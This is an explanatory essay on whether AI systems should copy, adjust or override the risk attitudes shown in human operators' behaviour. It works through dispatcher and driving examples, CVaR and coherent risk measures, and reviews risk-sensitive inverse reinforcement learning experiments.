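# Should AI systems inherit the risk appetite revealed in human operator behavior?

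## The question and its terms

Many AI systems learn a job from records of people doing it. A driving system trains on hours of human driving, and a software agent may train on what its user approved and refused. These records reflect people's willingness to take risks as well as their skill. They show, for example, how small a gap a driver would pull out into, or how many of an agent's actions a user approved without reading. A system that reproduces the behavior tends to reproduce the willingness too, so its designer has to decide whether to keep, correct or replace it.

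A system can learn a person's risk appetite from little data. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, had ten people play a driving game in which they followed an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. From one minute of training data per person, their method learned and mimicked driving styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. The game has no bearing on which of those styles a car should have on a public road.

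Designers cannot avoid deciding how a system should treat risk. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, point out that any system that assigns costs to outcomes needs a rule for turning a range of possible costs into one number. The usual rule is to take the average, but they doubt that a passenger would be satisfied with a car that avoids crashing only on average. A car that judged by the worst case would never leave the garage. A system may also have a risk attitude without having learned anything from an operator. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports stable attitudes across navigation, medical triage and investment tasks.

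Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) hold in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that an AI agent suits its user best when it takes the attitude to risk that best fulfills the user's goals. That attitude may differ from the user's own, and much of the disagreement starts from this possible difference.

### The terms

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) lists several technical uses of the word "risk", including an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability and its statistical expectation value. A risk attitude, by contrast, is how strongly someone avoids or seeks a spread of outcomes, with that person's beliefs and values held fixed.

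*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates risk appetite with two coin flips. In the first you win 10 or lose 1, and in the second you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. Both have an expected value, or probability-weighted average payoff, of 4.5, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet. A risk-neutral person would, because they choose by expected value alone. A risk-averse person will give up some expected value to narrow the spread of payoffs, and a risk-seeking person will give some up to widen it.

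The operator is the person or organisation whose job the AI system does, or on whose behalf it acts, such as a pilot, a hospital or the owner of an email account. Accepted risk, also called revealed risk appetite, is the level of risk that someone's behavior shows they will take, whatever the reason. For example, a courier who keeps running amber lights accepts a high risk of a crash. The courier may enjoy the risk, underestimate it, or be paid by the parcel and unable to afford to stop. Only the first of these is a risk attitude, but the driving looks the same in all three cases.

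A stated threshold is the level of risk that a person or organisation says it will accept. A regulated threshold is the level that a law, a regulator or a binding procedure allows. Either can differ from the level of risk people accept in practice. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) defines "safe" as "without unacceptable risk", so a claim that a system is safe always depends on someone's threshold, but the definition does not specify whose.

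Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain a person's behavior. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) note in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that most versions assume the person is risk neutral. Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning estimates the person's risk attitude along with the goals.

### A dispatcher with two routes

Suppose a dispatcher has to send a vehicle across a city. The first route carries a sure delay of 10 minutes. The second usually has no delay at all, but it has a 1% chance of an incident that costs as much as 800 minutes of delay. The expected cost of the second route is

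$$0.01 \times 800 + 0.99 \times 0 = 8 \text{ minutes},$$

which is less than 10, so a risk-neutral dispatcher takes it.

The certainty equivalent measures how far another dispatcher departs from risk neutrality. It is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Experimenters find it by adjusting the sure amount until the person is indifferent between it and the gamble. For the risk-neutral dispatcher, the certainty equivalent of the second route is a sure delay of 8 minutes. A dispatcher who would accept a sure delay of 12 minutes to avoid that route is risk averse, and one who would choose the route over a sure delay of 6 minutes is risk seeking.

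A cautious dispatcher might look past the average and ask how bad the bad days are. One measure that does this is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost over the worst given share of outcomes. Take the worst 5%. In 100 typical trips on the second route, one costs 800 minutes and 99 cost nothing, so the worst five trips are the single incident and four uneventful runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.01 \times 800 + 0.04 \times 0}{0.05} = 160 \text{ minutes}.$$

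A certain delay of 10 minutes has a CVaR of 10 minutes, whatever share of the worst outcomes is averaged. A dispatcher who judges by CVaR at 5% therefore chooses the certain delay, and would still choose it if it were any length under 160 minutes.

Textbooks often give CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond a cut-off, here the 95th percentile of delay. This shortcut works for smooth distributions but fails on the second route, where the 95th percentile is zero. Every trip there has a delay of at least zero, so the shortcut returns 8, the average over all trips. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*, which is another name for CVaR, that the shortcut averages over more than the chosen share when many outcomes tie at the cut-off. The correct calculation averages exactly the worst 5% of outcomes. Rare, severe accidents produce lumpy distributions like this one, so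 the error could unintentionally make a cautious system risk-neutral.

The smaller the share, the more cautious the measure. At 100%, CVaR is the expected cost, 8 minutes, and at 1% or below it is the worst case, 800 minutes. In between, CVaR on this route equals 8 divided by the share, so the two routes tie when the dispatcher averages over the worst 80% of outcomes. A dispatcher who averages over a smaller share takes the sure delay. Even a mild aversion to risk is therefore enough to change the choice, which is one reason the example is useful.

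Neither dispatcher seems to be making a mistake. The Society for Risk Analysis lists large populations among the settings where expected consequences can be informative. A firm that sends 10,000 vehicles a year down the second route can expect about 100 incidents and lose about 80,000 minutes, compared with 100,000 minutes on the first. If the incidents are independent, that saving is close to dependable. A dispatcher responsible for one ambulance tonight can't rely on that average. An organisation and its employee can therefore agree on every number in a gamble and still have reason to want different choices from the machine that decides.

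### Copying, adjusting and overriding

Suppose a system is replacing a dispatcher who, according to the records, chose the sure delay every time this pair of routes came up. The system's designer has three broad options.

Copying means using the inferred attitude as it is. The system takes the sure delay, as the dispatcher did.

Adjusting means correcting the inferred attitude before acting on it. Suppose an interview reveals that the dispatcher believed incidents were three times as common as they are. At a 3% chance, the expected loss on the second route would be 24 minutes, so even a perfectly risk-neutral person with that belief would take the sure delay. The apparent caution came from a mistaken estimate. Once that is corrected, the system takes the second route, as the dispatcher would have wanted with better information. But a correction doesn't always change the choice. If the dispatcher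 does judge by the worst 5% of outcomes, and the designer thinks this excessive and softens it to the worst 50%, the loss on the second route still averages 16 minutes across those outcomes and the system still takes the sure delay.

Overriding means replacing the inferred attitude with one set by someone else. Because it runs thousands of trips, the firm may order risk neutrality, and the system then takes the second route whatever the dispatcher used to do. A regulator might instead require CVaR at 5% of every system, so that even one replacing a risk-neutral dispatcher waits. Finance offers a precedent. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee changed its guidelines for banks to make CVaR the measure of market risk. They also imagine a "Robot Certification Agency" that demands a deposit from a robot's owner to cover what the robot might cost. For the dispatcher's second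 route, a risk-neutral agency would set the deposit at the price of 8 minutes, while one that looks only at the worst case would set it at the price of 800.

Real designs often fall between these options. Clatterbuck and colleagues set out seven arrangements, ordered by how much control the developer keeps. At one end is pure deference to the user, which is copying. Next come deference with guardrails, where the system follows the user except for attitudes the developer deems unreasonable, and default attitudes that shift partway toward the user's. Both are forms of adjusting. At the other end, the developer fixes one risk profile for everybody, which is overriding. Two of the arrangements are harder to classify. A system that adopts the attitude common in the user's demographic group copies the group rather than the user. A menu of systems with fixed attitudes overrides the user's habits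 but lets the user choose which system to use, much as investment firms offer a conservative fund and an aggressive one.

Nobody in this literature argues that AI systems should copy their operators' risk attitudes without limit. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a motorist who drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit and cuts across lanes, and say it would be unacceptable to fit a self-driving car to that person's preferences. The harder cases are like the dispatcher's, where a sensible person could hold any of the attitudes involved. Philosophers faced this problem before it came up for AI, when they asked whether a doctor or next of kin who chooses for a patient must adopt the patient's attitude to risk.

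### Why the question is not about goals

Much of the work on making AI systems do what people want concerns goals: which outcomes a system should pursue, and how much each should count. Settling the goals does not settle the system's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They agree that the chance of getting a table at the new restaurant is about 50%, and that the mediocre one is certain to have room. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. An AI assistant given only their valuations and the odds could not determine which restaurant to choose for either of them.

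Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a more serious case with the same structure as the dispatcher's. A patient who values each remaining year of life equally must choose between two treatments. The first will certainly shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it, an expected loss of 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient would take the second, but taking the first also seems reasonable. If it is, values and probabilities do not determine the rational choice, and whoever chooses for the patient needs more information.

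A standard objection is that Kate may simply value things differently from Nate, and that her apparent risk attitude is a fact about her goals that hasn't been described carefully enough. Orthodox expected utility theory treats risk attitudes in roughly this way. Each outcome is given a number, its utility, and the recommended choice is the one with the highest average utility. Aversion to risk over money then means that each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before, and aversion to risk over time means that each extra minute of delay subtracts a little more.

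The reply is that the same curve can describe people who avoid risk for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum. The theory has to give both the same curve, which misrepresents how much the second drinker values another cup. Relying on the curve alone also has an odd consequence. If someone would turn down an even chance of losing \$100 or gaining \$110 at any level of wealth, the theory implies that they must also turn down an even chance of losing \$1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

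Lara Buchak, a philosopher, keeps the two things apart. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvements on it, but it weights each improvement by a function $r$ of the probability of getting it, where ordinary theory uses the probability itself. If a minute of delay always counts as one unit of loss, the dispatcher's second route is worth

$$-800 + r(0.99) \times 800.$$

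With $r(p) = p$ this is −8, the risk-neutral answer. With $r(p) = p^2$, which gives less weight to uncertain benefits, it is about −16, so the dispatcher takes the sure delay even though they care about minutes exactly as the risk-neutral colleague does. Defenders of the orthodox theory can reply that the outcomes should be described more fully, to include regret or worry. This preserves the formula but makes "goals" cover nearly everything about a person.

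The dispute has practical consequences for a machine that learns from records. Two dispatchers might both take the sure 10-minute delay for different reasons. The first has perishable cargo that spoils after a few hours, so an 800-minute incident does as much harm as 1,200 minutes of ordinary delay. The expected harm of the second route is then equivalent to 12 minutes of ordinary delay, and even a risk-neutral person would avoid it. The second dispatcher has ordinary cargo and judges routes by CVaR at 5%. Suppose a third route opens, with a 10% chance of an 80-minute delay and otherwise no delay. Nothing spoils in 80 minutes, so the first dispatcher expects a delay of 8 minutes and takes the new route. The second looks at the worst 5% of trips, all of which are delayed by 80 minutes, and stays with the sure delay. A system that assumed risk neutrality could fit both dispatchers' old records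 by supposing that incidents are very harmful. It would then predict that both take the new route, which is wrong for the second dispatcher.

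## Recovering an attitude to risk from behavior

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are risk neutral. In 2017 two groups of engineers published ways to estimate a person's attitude to risk from behavior instead. One group fitted a curve from behavioral economics that describes how strongly a person reacts to gains and losses. The other estimated the range of probabilities that a person seems to guard against.

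### Why the standard method assumes risk neutrality

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The system then works out a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behavior than a policy. A designer can also apply the reward function to situations that the person never faced.

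Working backwards from actions requires a theory of how people get from rewards to actions. The standard theory is that they choose the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(x_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $R(x_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $x_t$, and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the average enters this formula, so it treats the person as risk neutral.

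Real people are less consistent than the formula, so in the most widely used version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an action's probability rises exponentially with its expected value, and worse actions keep some probability. This allows for random mistakes, but a risk-averse person's choices deviate consistently toward safer options, and the method can fit that pattern only by changing the rewards.

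Researchers keep assuming risk neutrality largely because it makes the computation manageable. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a program can value a long series of decisions one step at a time, working back from the end. CVaR can't be split up this way, because a day can be among the worst 5% of days without every minute of it being among the worst 5% of minutes. Any method that drops risk neutrality therefore needs another way to handle a series of decisions.

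### Fitting a curve for gains and losses

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as known and estimate how a person responds to them. They borrow the shape of the response from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people actually choose. People in this model judge each outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. With the reference point at $y_0$, the value of an outcome $y$ is

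$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+ (y - y_0)^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > y_0 \\ -k_- (y_0 - y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le y_0. \end{cases}$$

The factors $k_+$ and $k_-$ set the weight of gains and losses, and the exponents set the curvature. Exponents below 1 describe someone who avoids risk among gains and seeks it among losses, the usual result in experiments with one-off choices. Exponents above 1 describe the reverse. If all four parameters equal 1, the person is risk neutral.

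The next step turns the curve into a judgment on a gamble. With the reference point at zero, as in all of Ratliff and Mazumdar's tests, the value of a gamble $Y$ is the number $z$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}[v(Y - z)] = 0.$$

This $z$ is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which possible good and bad surprises balance. Take the dispatcher's second route, with its 1% chance of an 800-minute incident, and count delay as negative. If all parameters are 1, then $z = -8$, the risk-neutral answer. If losses count double, the equation becomes

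$$0.01 \times 2 \times (-800 - z) + 0.99 \times (0 - z) = 0,$$

and $z$ is about −15.8, so the dispatcher prefers the sure delay of 10 minutes. The preference switches when losses weigh about 1.25 times as much as gains. With the exponents held at 1, a single choice of the sure delay therefore reveals that the dispatcher's loss weight is at least that high. More choices at different odds would narrow the range.

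For decisions in sequence, Ratliff and Mazumdar modify Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(x, a)$ of how good each action is in each situation. After each attempt, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate in proportion to the surprise, meaning the gap between how things went and how the estimate said they would go. Ratliff and Mazumdar pass the surprise through $v$ first:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\, v\!\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\right).$$

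Here $r$ is the reward received, $x'$ is the next situation and $\alpha$ is the step size. When $k_-$ is larger than $k_+$, a bad surprise lowers the estimate more than an equally large good surprise raises it, so actions with uncertain results get lower values. The original prospect-theory curve is a problem here because it becomes infinitely steep at the reference point when its exponents are below 1. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift each half of the curve slightly to remove the steep spot, and prove that the estimates then converge to a single answer.

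The inverse problem is to find the parameters, written together as $\theta$, from recorded actions. The algorithm begins with a guess and computes the $Q$ values that a person with those parameters would have. It converts them into probabilities of action and measures how badly these fit the record:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_\theta(x,a')}}, \qquad \ell(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,a)} w(x,a) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

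The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action, and $w(x,a)$ is how often the record contains action $a$ in situation $x$. The loss $\ell$ is high when the person often took actions that are unlikely under the guessed parameters. The algorithm changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Finding that direction requires the derivative of $Q$, but $Q$ has no formula to differentiate because it is the end point of a long calculation. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove in their main theorem that the derivative is the end point of a similar calculation, which a computer can also carry out.

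Their first test used Grid World, a standard toy problem in which a simulated agent crosses a board of squares. The agent moved in the direction it chose with probability 0.93 and slipped in each of the seven other directions with probability 0.01. One kind of square ended the trip with a reward of 1 and another ended it with a penalty of 1, so a path close to the penalty squares was risky. Different parameters produced five routes, from risk seeking to strongly loss averse. Given 1,000 recorded trips, the algorithm found parameters that reproduced the agent's most likely route in every case. Ratliff and Mazumdar also measured the distance between the agent's true action probabilities and the recovered ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance for the modified curve was between 0.010 and 0.013.

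They then limited the algorithm to an exponential curve, which bends the same way everywhere, although the simulated agent avoided risk among gains and sought it among losses. The average distance rose to 0.054, from 0.015 with the right kind of curve, yet the recovered agent still took the same most likely route. Agreement on the usual route is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has found the right attitude to risk. The algorithm also needs a lot of data. Its error fell roughly with the square root of the number of recorded trips, so halving the error takes nearly four times as many trips, and that much data is harder to get from people than from simulations.

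The second test looked more realistic. Ratliff and Mazumdar used real Uber prices and travel times to simulate a passenger in Washington, D.C., at 5 a.m., who can either ride now or wait for a better price. The price multiplier moved among four levels, from 1.0 to 2.2. Its probability of staying the same from one three-minute step to the next was 0.88 at the lowest level and 0.55 at the highest. The model penalized waiting, and a passenger who waited until the end had to ride at whatever price then applied. Passengers who weighed losses more heavily took the ride more readily. Average distances between true and recovered behavior ranged from about 0.001 to 0.013. Because the passengers were simulated, this test, like the first, shows that the algorithm can recover an attitude that a programmer put in, which is necessary for inferring a real person's attitude but much easier.

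### Coherent risk measures and the risk envelope

Singh and colleagues object that this approach requires a designer to choose the form of the curve in advance, with little to go on, and requires the computer to solve the whole decision problem again for each new guess. They prefer to assume only that a person's way of judging risk obeys four rules, and to use the data to choose among all the ways that obey them.

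A risk measure $\rho$ turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number. Artzner and three co-authors, writing about finance in 1999, called a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if $Z \le Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. A route that is never slower than another cannot be riskier.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z + a) = \rho(Z) + a$. Adding a certain 5 minutes to a route adds exactly 5 to its risk.
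- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda \rho(Z)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling every possible delay doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all the axioms. The 95th percentile of delay fails the last one. If a route has a 4% chance of an incident that causes an 800-minute delay, and no delay otherwise, its 95th percentile is zero. If a firm sends one vehicle down each of two such routes and the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one incident is almost 8%, so the 95th percentile of the combined delay is 800 minutes.

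Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four axioms as a description of people. It implies that someone who prefers a gamble to a sure delay will still prefer it when every delay in both options is a hundred times as long. Plenty of people would gamble with ten minutes but not with seventeen hours. Ratliff and Mazumdar work with a wider class of risk measures that does not need this axiom.

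The axioms lead to a surprisingly simple result, the representation theorem. A risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

A person with a coherent attitude to risk acts as if they had a set of probability distributions in mind and always prepared for the worst one. This set is the risk envelope. If it contains only the true distribution, the person is risk neutral, and if it contains every possible distribution, the person looks only at the worst case. CVaR at 5% lies in between, with an envelope containing every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it really is. For the dispatcher's second route, this allows the probability of an incident to be as high as 20%. Since 20% of 800 minutes is 160 minutes, the result is the same as the average of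 the worst 5% of trips.

An envelope can also describe an aversion to unknown odds, which expected utility theory cannot. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black pays \$10. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, because it would have to hold fewer than 50 red balls in one case and fewer than 50 black balls in the other. Someone whose envelope covers many possible proportions assumes the worst one for each bet, and so avoids the second urn both times.

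For a single decision with known costs, Singh and colleagues find the envelope by elimination. They begin with every possible distribution and discard those that would have led the person to act differently. Suppose a dispatcher takes the second route instead of accepting a certain delay of 12 minutes. Any distribution that puts the chance of an incident above 1.5% gives that route an expected delay of more than 12 minutes. A dispatcher who guarded against such a distribution would have refused the route, so all of these distributions can be discarded. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, about 20 observations brought the estimate close to the true envelope. With fewer observations, the estimate still contains distributions that the person does not guard against, which makes the person look more cautious than they are.

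Driving is harder, because a driver prepares for several things that the car ahead might do and shows a reaction only to the one that happens. Elimination would need the missing reactions as well. Singh and colleagues switch to a likelihood model, which gives up the guarantee that the estimate contains the true envelope. It starts with an envelope of adjustable size and a cost function of adjustable weights. For each sequence of steering and pedal inputs $u$ that the driver might choose, a program works back from the end of a short planning period and computes the highest expected cost $\tau(u)$ over the envelope. The driver then chooses $u$ with probability

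$$\Pr(u) \propto e^{-\beta \tau(u)},$$

so inputs with lower risk-adjusted cost are exponentially more likely. The program adjusts the envelope and the cost weights together until the inputs that the driver really chose are as likely as possible. What the driver wants and how the driver treats uncertainty thus come out of the same fit, as two separate sets of numbers.

### Ten drivers and an erratic leader

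Singh and colleagues tested the likelihood model on their car-following game, which the ten participants played on a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car performed a random maneuver. It held its course, accelerated, or braked with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four maneuvers but not the probabilities. They practiced for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

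The cost function penalized six things: being too close to the leader, being too far behind, a difference in speed, jerky acceleration, driving to one side of the leader and leaving the road. The envelope set upper and lower limits on the probability of each maneuver. The model assumed that drivers planned about three seconds ahead, choosing from typical inputs that the researchers extracted from each driver's training data.

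The baseline model used the same costs and planning as the risk-sensitive model but averaged over the true probabilities. Both models predicted each of 51 segments of 1.5 seconds in the test drive. The figures below are the percentages by which the risk-sensitive model reduced prediction error relative to the baseline, and a negative figure means it did worse.

| Participant | Distance to leader | Forward speed | Sideways position | Sideways speed |
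|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

The first two columns matter most, since the danger came from the leader's braking and accelerating. In both, the improvement averages about 11% across the ten drivers but varies widely. It is largest for participants 2, 5, 6 and 9, which Singh and colleagues attribute to a stronger aversion to risk or to unknown odds. The two models did about equally well for participant 4.

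Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths behind the leader. The inferred envelope put the leader's chance of braking anywhere from 50% to 85%, though the true figure was 30%, and put its chance of accelerating very low. The driver may have disliked the risk or overestimated how often the leader braked. When the gap shrank to less than four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that the driver would brake, with a probability of 0.89. The risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely and favored some paths that brought the cars closer still. The risk-sensitive model did noticeably worse in four segments, all with the cars about five or six lengths apart. In three of them it predicted more caution than the driver showed, and in the fourth it predicted weaker braking. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to overfitting and suggest that more training data would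 reduce them.

Participant 5 was cautious in a different way. This driver's envelope gave braking a very low probability but allowed a wide range of probabilities for acceleration, and the driver often braked in advance to keep a distance. Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the envelope showed no marked bias toward any maneuver. The risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one, so the two should perform equally well for such a driver.

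Participant 5's cost weights show the dispatcher problem in real data. The risk-neutral model could explain the early braking only through the driver's goals. Its weight on being too close was 0.19, compared with 0.07 in the risk-sensitive model, and its weight on falling behind was 0.23, compared with 0.64. A designer who read the risk-neutral weights as preferences would conclude that this driver cared little about keeping up. For participant 2, the main weights hardly differed between the models, so most of the improvement came from the envelope.

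This is fairly good evidence that assuming risk neutrality distorts what a system learns about some people, but weaker evidence for envelopes in particular. The experiment did not compare envelopes with a model that uses a curve for gains and losses, so it doesn't show which describes drivers better. Ratliff and Mazumdar defend the curve by arguing that a regulator or designer can read a loss weight directly. They also criticize an early version of the envelope method for failing to separate the rewards from the way a person decides.

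### What later work added

A minute of driving may contain few moments that reveal the driver's attitude to risk. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that in one early driving game the estimated envelope for a participant still covered almost every possible distribution, and many observations had ruled out nothing new. They therefore let the learning program control the leading car. For each possible maneuver, the program predicts which distributions the driver's next action could rule out, and it favors maneuvers likely to rule out distributions that earlier observations had not.

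In 30 runs on each of six randomly generated simulated systems, this version reached accurate predictions faster and varied less from run to run. The test with people provided much less evidence. Chen and colleagues could not have the same person drive once with each version, because participants changed their style between sessions to "do better", so they analyzed one continuous session instead. In it, a risk-seeking driver kept up a high speed for about four seconds while closing in on the leader, and that one stage determined most of the envelope's boundary. Their program would have favored the maneuver that produced that stage.

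On a real road, a learner using this technique would have to create the moments that reveal most about a person's limits, and those moments tend to be dangerous. Ratliff and Mazumdar had already warned that people may opt out if a system exposes them to risk in order to learn.

Chen and colleagues also assume that a driver's envelope stays fixed, though they admit that people adjust as they gain experience. A study of risky choice from the same year, *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019), suggests how much recent events can matter. In it, 23 students in Beijing each inflated 30 virtual balloons. Each pump earned 10 points, but if a balloon burst, its points were lost. The bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128, so the best plan was to stop after 64, which yields an average of 320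 points per balloon. The students averaged 29 pumps and about 206 points.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so their model could represent caution only as a feature of the rewards. They divided the students at the median into a bolder group, which averaged about 39 pumps, and a more cautious group, which averaged about 18. The cautious group's choices depended more on whether the previous balloon had burst at the same point, while the bolder group's depended more on the current number of pumps. The model also predicted the bolder group better. Thirty balloons per student were too few to fit the model to individuals, so the study cannot establish any one operator's attitude to risk. The results do suggest that a system observing a person just after a bad outcome may record more caution than it would a week later.

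Other work returns to the confusion between goals and attitudes. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, simulate a robot that moves among pedestrians and learns from comparisons, in which a user says which of two actions is better. They use cumulative prospect theory, which adds to the curve for gains and losses a rule for distorting probabilities:

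$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}.$$

In this formula $\gamma$ is not a discount factor. When $\gamma$ is 0.61, one of the values they used, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 8%. Ratliff and Mazumdar's curve changes how much a collision matters, whereas this rule also changes how likely it seems.

One learner estimated the goals together with the parameters of cumulative prospect theory, and the other assumed that users judged options by their average outcome. When the simulated users were risk sensitive, the first learner chose better actions on new scenes and kept improving with more data, while the second continued to make larger errors. When the users did judge by the average, the simpler learner did better because it had less to estimate. A designer with little data about a nearly risk-neutral user might therefore do better without modeling risk. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested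 the approach with human users.

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) treats the rewards themselves as uncertain, so the same action in the same situation may bring a high reward one day and a low one the next. Its method estimates the whole range of rewards for each action by comparing the full distribution of the expert's results with the learner's, whereas older methods compare only the averages. In one test, an agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with an unpredictable reward, and it chose the reliable one in nine of ten recorded trips. The method inferred from those ten trips where the rewards were and that one of them was unpredictable, while a method that matched only averages missed the unpredictability.

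Wu and colleagues' method reached 98% to 103% of the expert's score on three simulated robots that faced rare, heavy penalties, using ten demonstrations per robot. ValueDICE, a risk-neutral method, reached 29% to 54%. Copying the expert's actions without inferring rewards also beat ValueDICE on all three robots. When a system only has to repeat a cautious expert's behavior in familiar conditions, copying actions can therefore work better than relying on a wrong theory of the expert's goals.

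However, this method does not recover the expert's attitude to risk, because the designer chooses the risk measure beforehand, usually CVaR at 5%. The simulated experts had also trained on a CVaR objective. Wu and colleagues report that the exact choice matters little as long as it is not too far from the expert's real preference, so the designer needs a rough idea of that preference already. They list learning the measure from demonstrations as future work.

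Two related lines of research also avoid measuring attitudes to risk. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), as Wu and colleagues describe it, assumes that the rewards are known and trains a system to reproduce the full spread of an expert's results. The system would inherit the expert's appetite for risk without anyone estimating it. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) infers where danger lies from the areas people avoid and the detours they take in videos. A robot could learn from this that people keep clear of a hot stove, but it would still need information on how close its owner is willing to let it go.

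The methods have improved since 2017. A learner can now look for informative situations, account for how people distort small probabilities, and estimate rewards that vary. The evidence from people has grown much less. Among these studies, only those of Singh and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues estimated a person's attitude to risk from that person's own choices, and both used car-following games.

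### How far the experiments reach

Ten drivers are enough to show that people differ, but too few to show how attitudes are distributed among drivers in general. Each driver's score also rests on one short test drive, whose 51 segments are not independent trials because they are consecutive. Singh and colleagues picked the six cost features by hand for this task, so anything else a driver cared about would have ended up in the cost weights, the envelope or the random error. Their leading car also did not react to the follower, whereas drivers on a real road respond to one another.

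The simulator also lowered the stakes, since nobody could be hurt, and participants were told to follow as closely as possible, a habit that driving instructors try to prevent. A person might stay three car lengths behind a simulated car and eight behind a real one. The inferred attitude has not yet been shown to carry over from the game to the road, and Singh and colleagues named tests on an autonomous car as a next step.

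Even a large study on public roads would leave a further gap, because all these experiments score a model by how well it predicts or reproduces behavior. A model that predicted a reckless driver's every move would score just as well as one that did the same for a careful driver. The envelope for participant 2 achieved its 22% improvement by anticipating that driver's braking. Prediction error does not measure whether a car that behaved as if the leader had at least an even chance of braking would be sensibly careful or tiresome to ride in, or whether its sudden slowing would endanger the car behind.

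## What observed choices leave undecided

A designer can predict a dispatcher's choices perfectly and still be wrong about the reasons for them. A dispatcher who always accepts a sure delay of 10 minutes over a 1% chance of losing 800 minutes may know the odds, care only about minutes, and dislike risk. But a risk-neutral dispatcher who believes the chance of an incident is 1.5% would choose the same way, because the expected loss is then 12 minutes. So would a risk-neutral dispatcher with perishable cargo who knows the odds but counts an incident as 1,200 minutes of ordinary delay, which also makes the expected loss 12 minutes.

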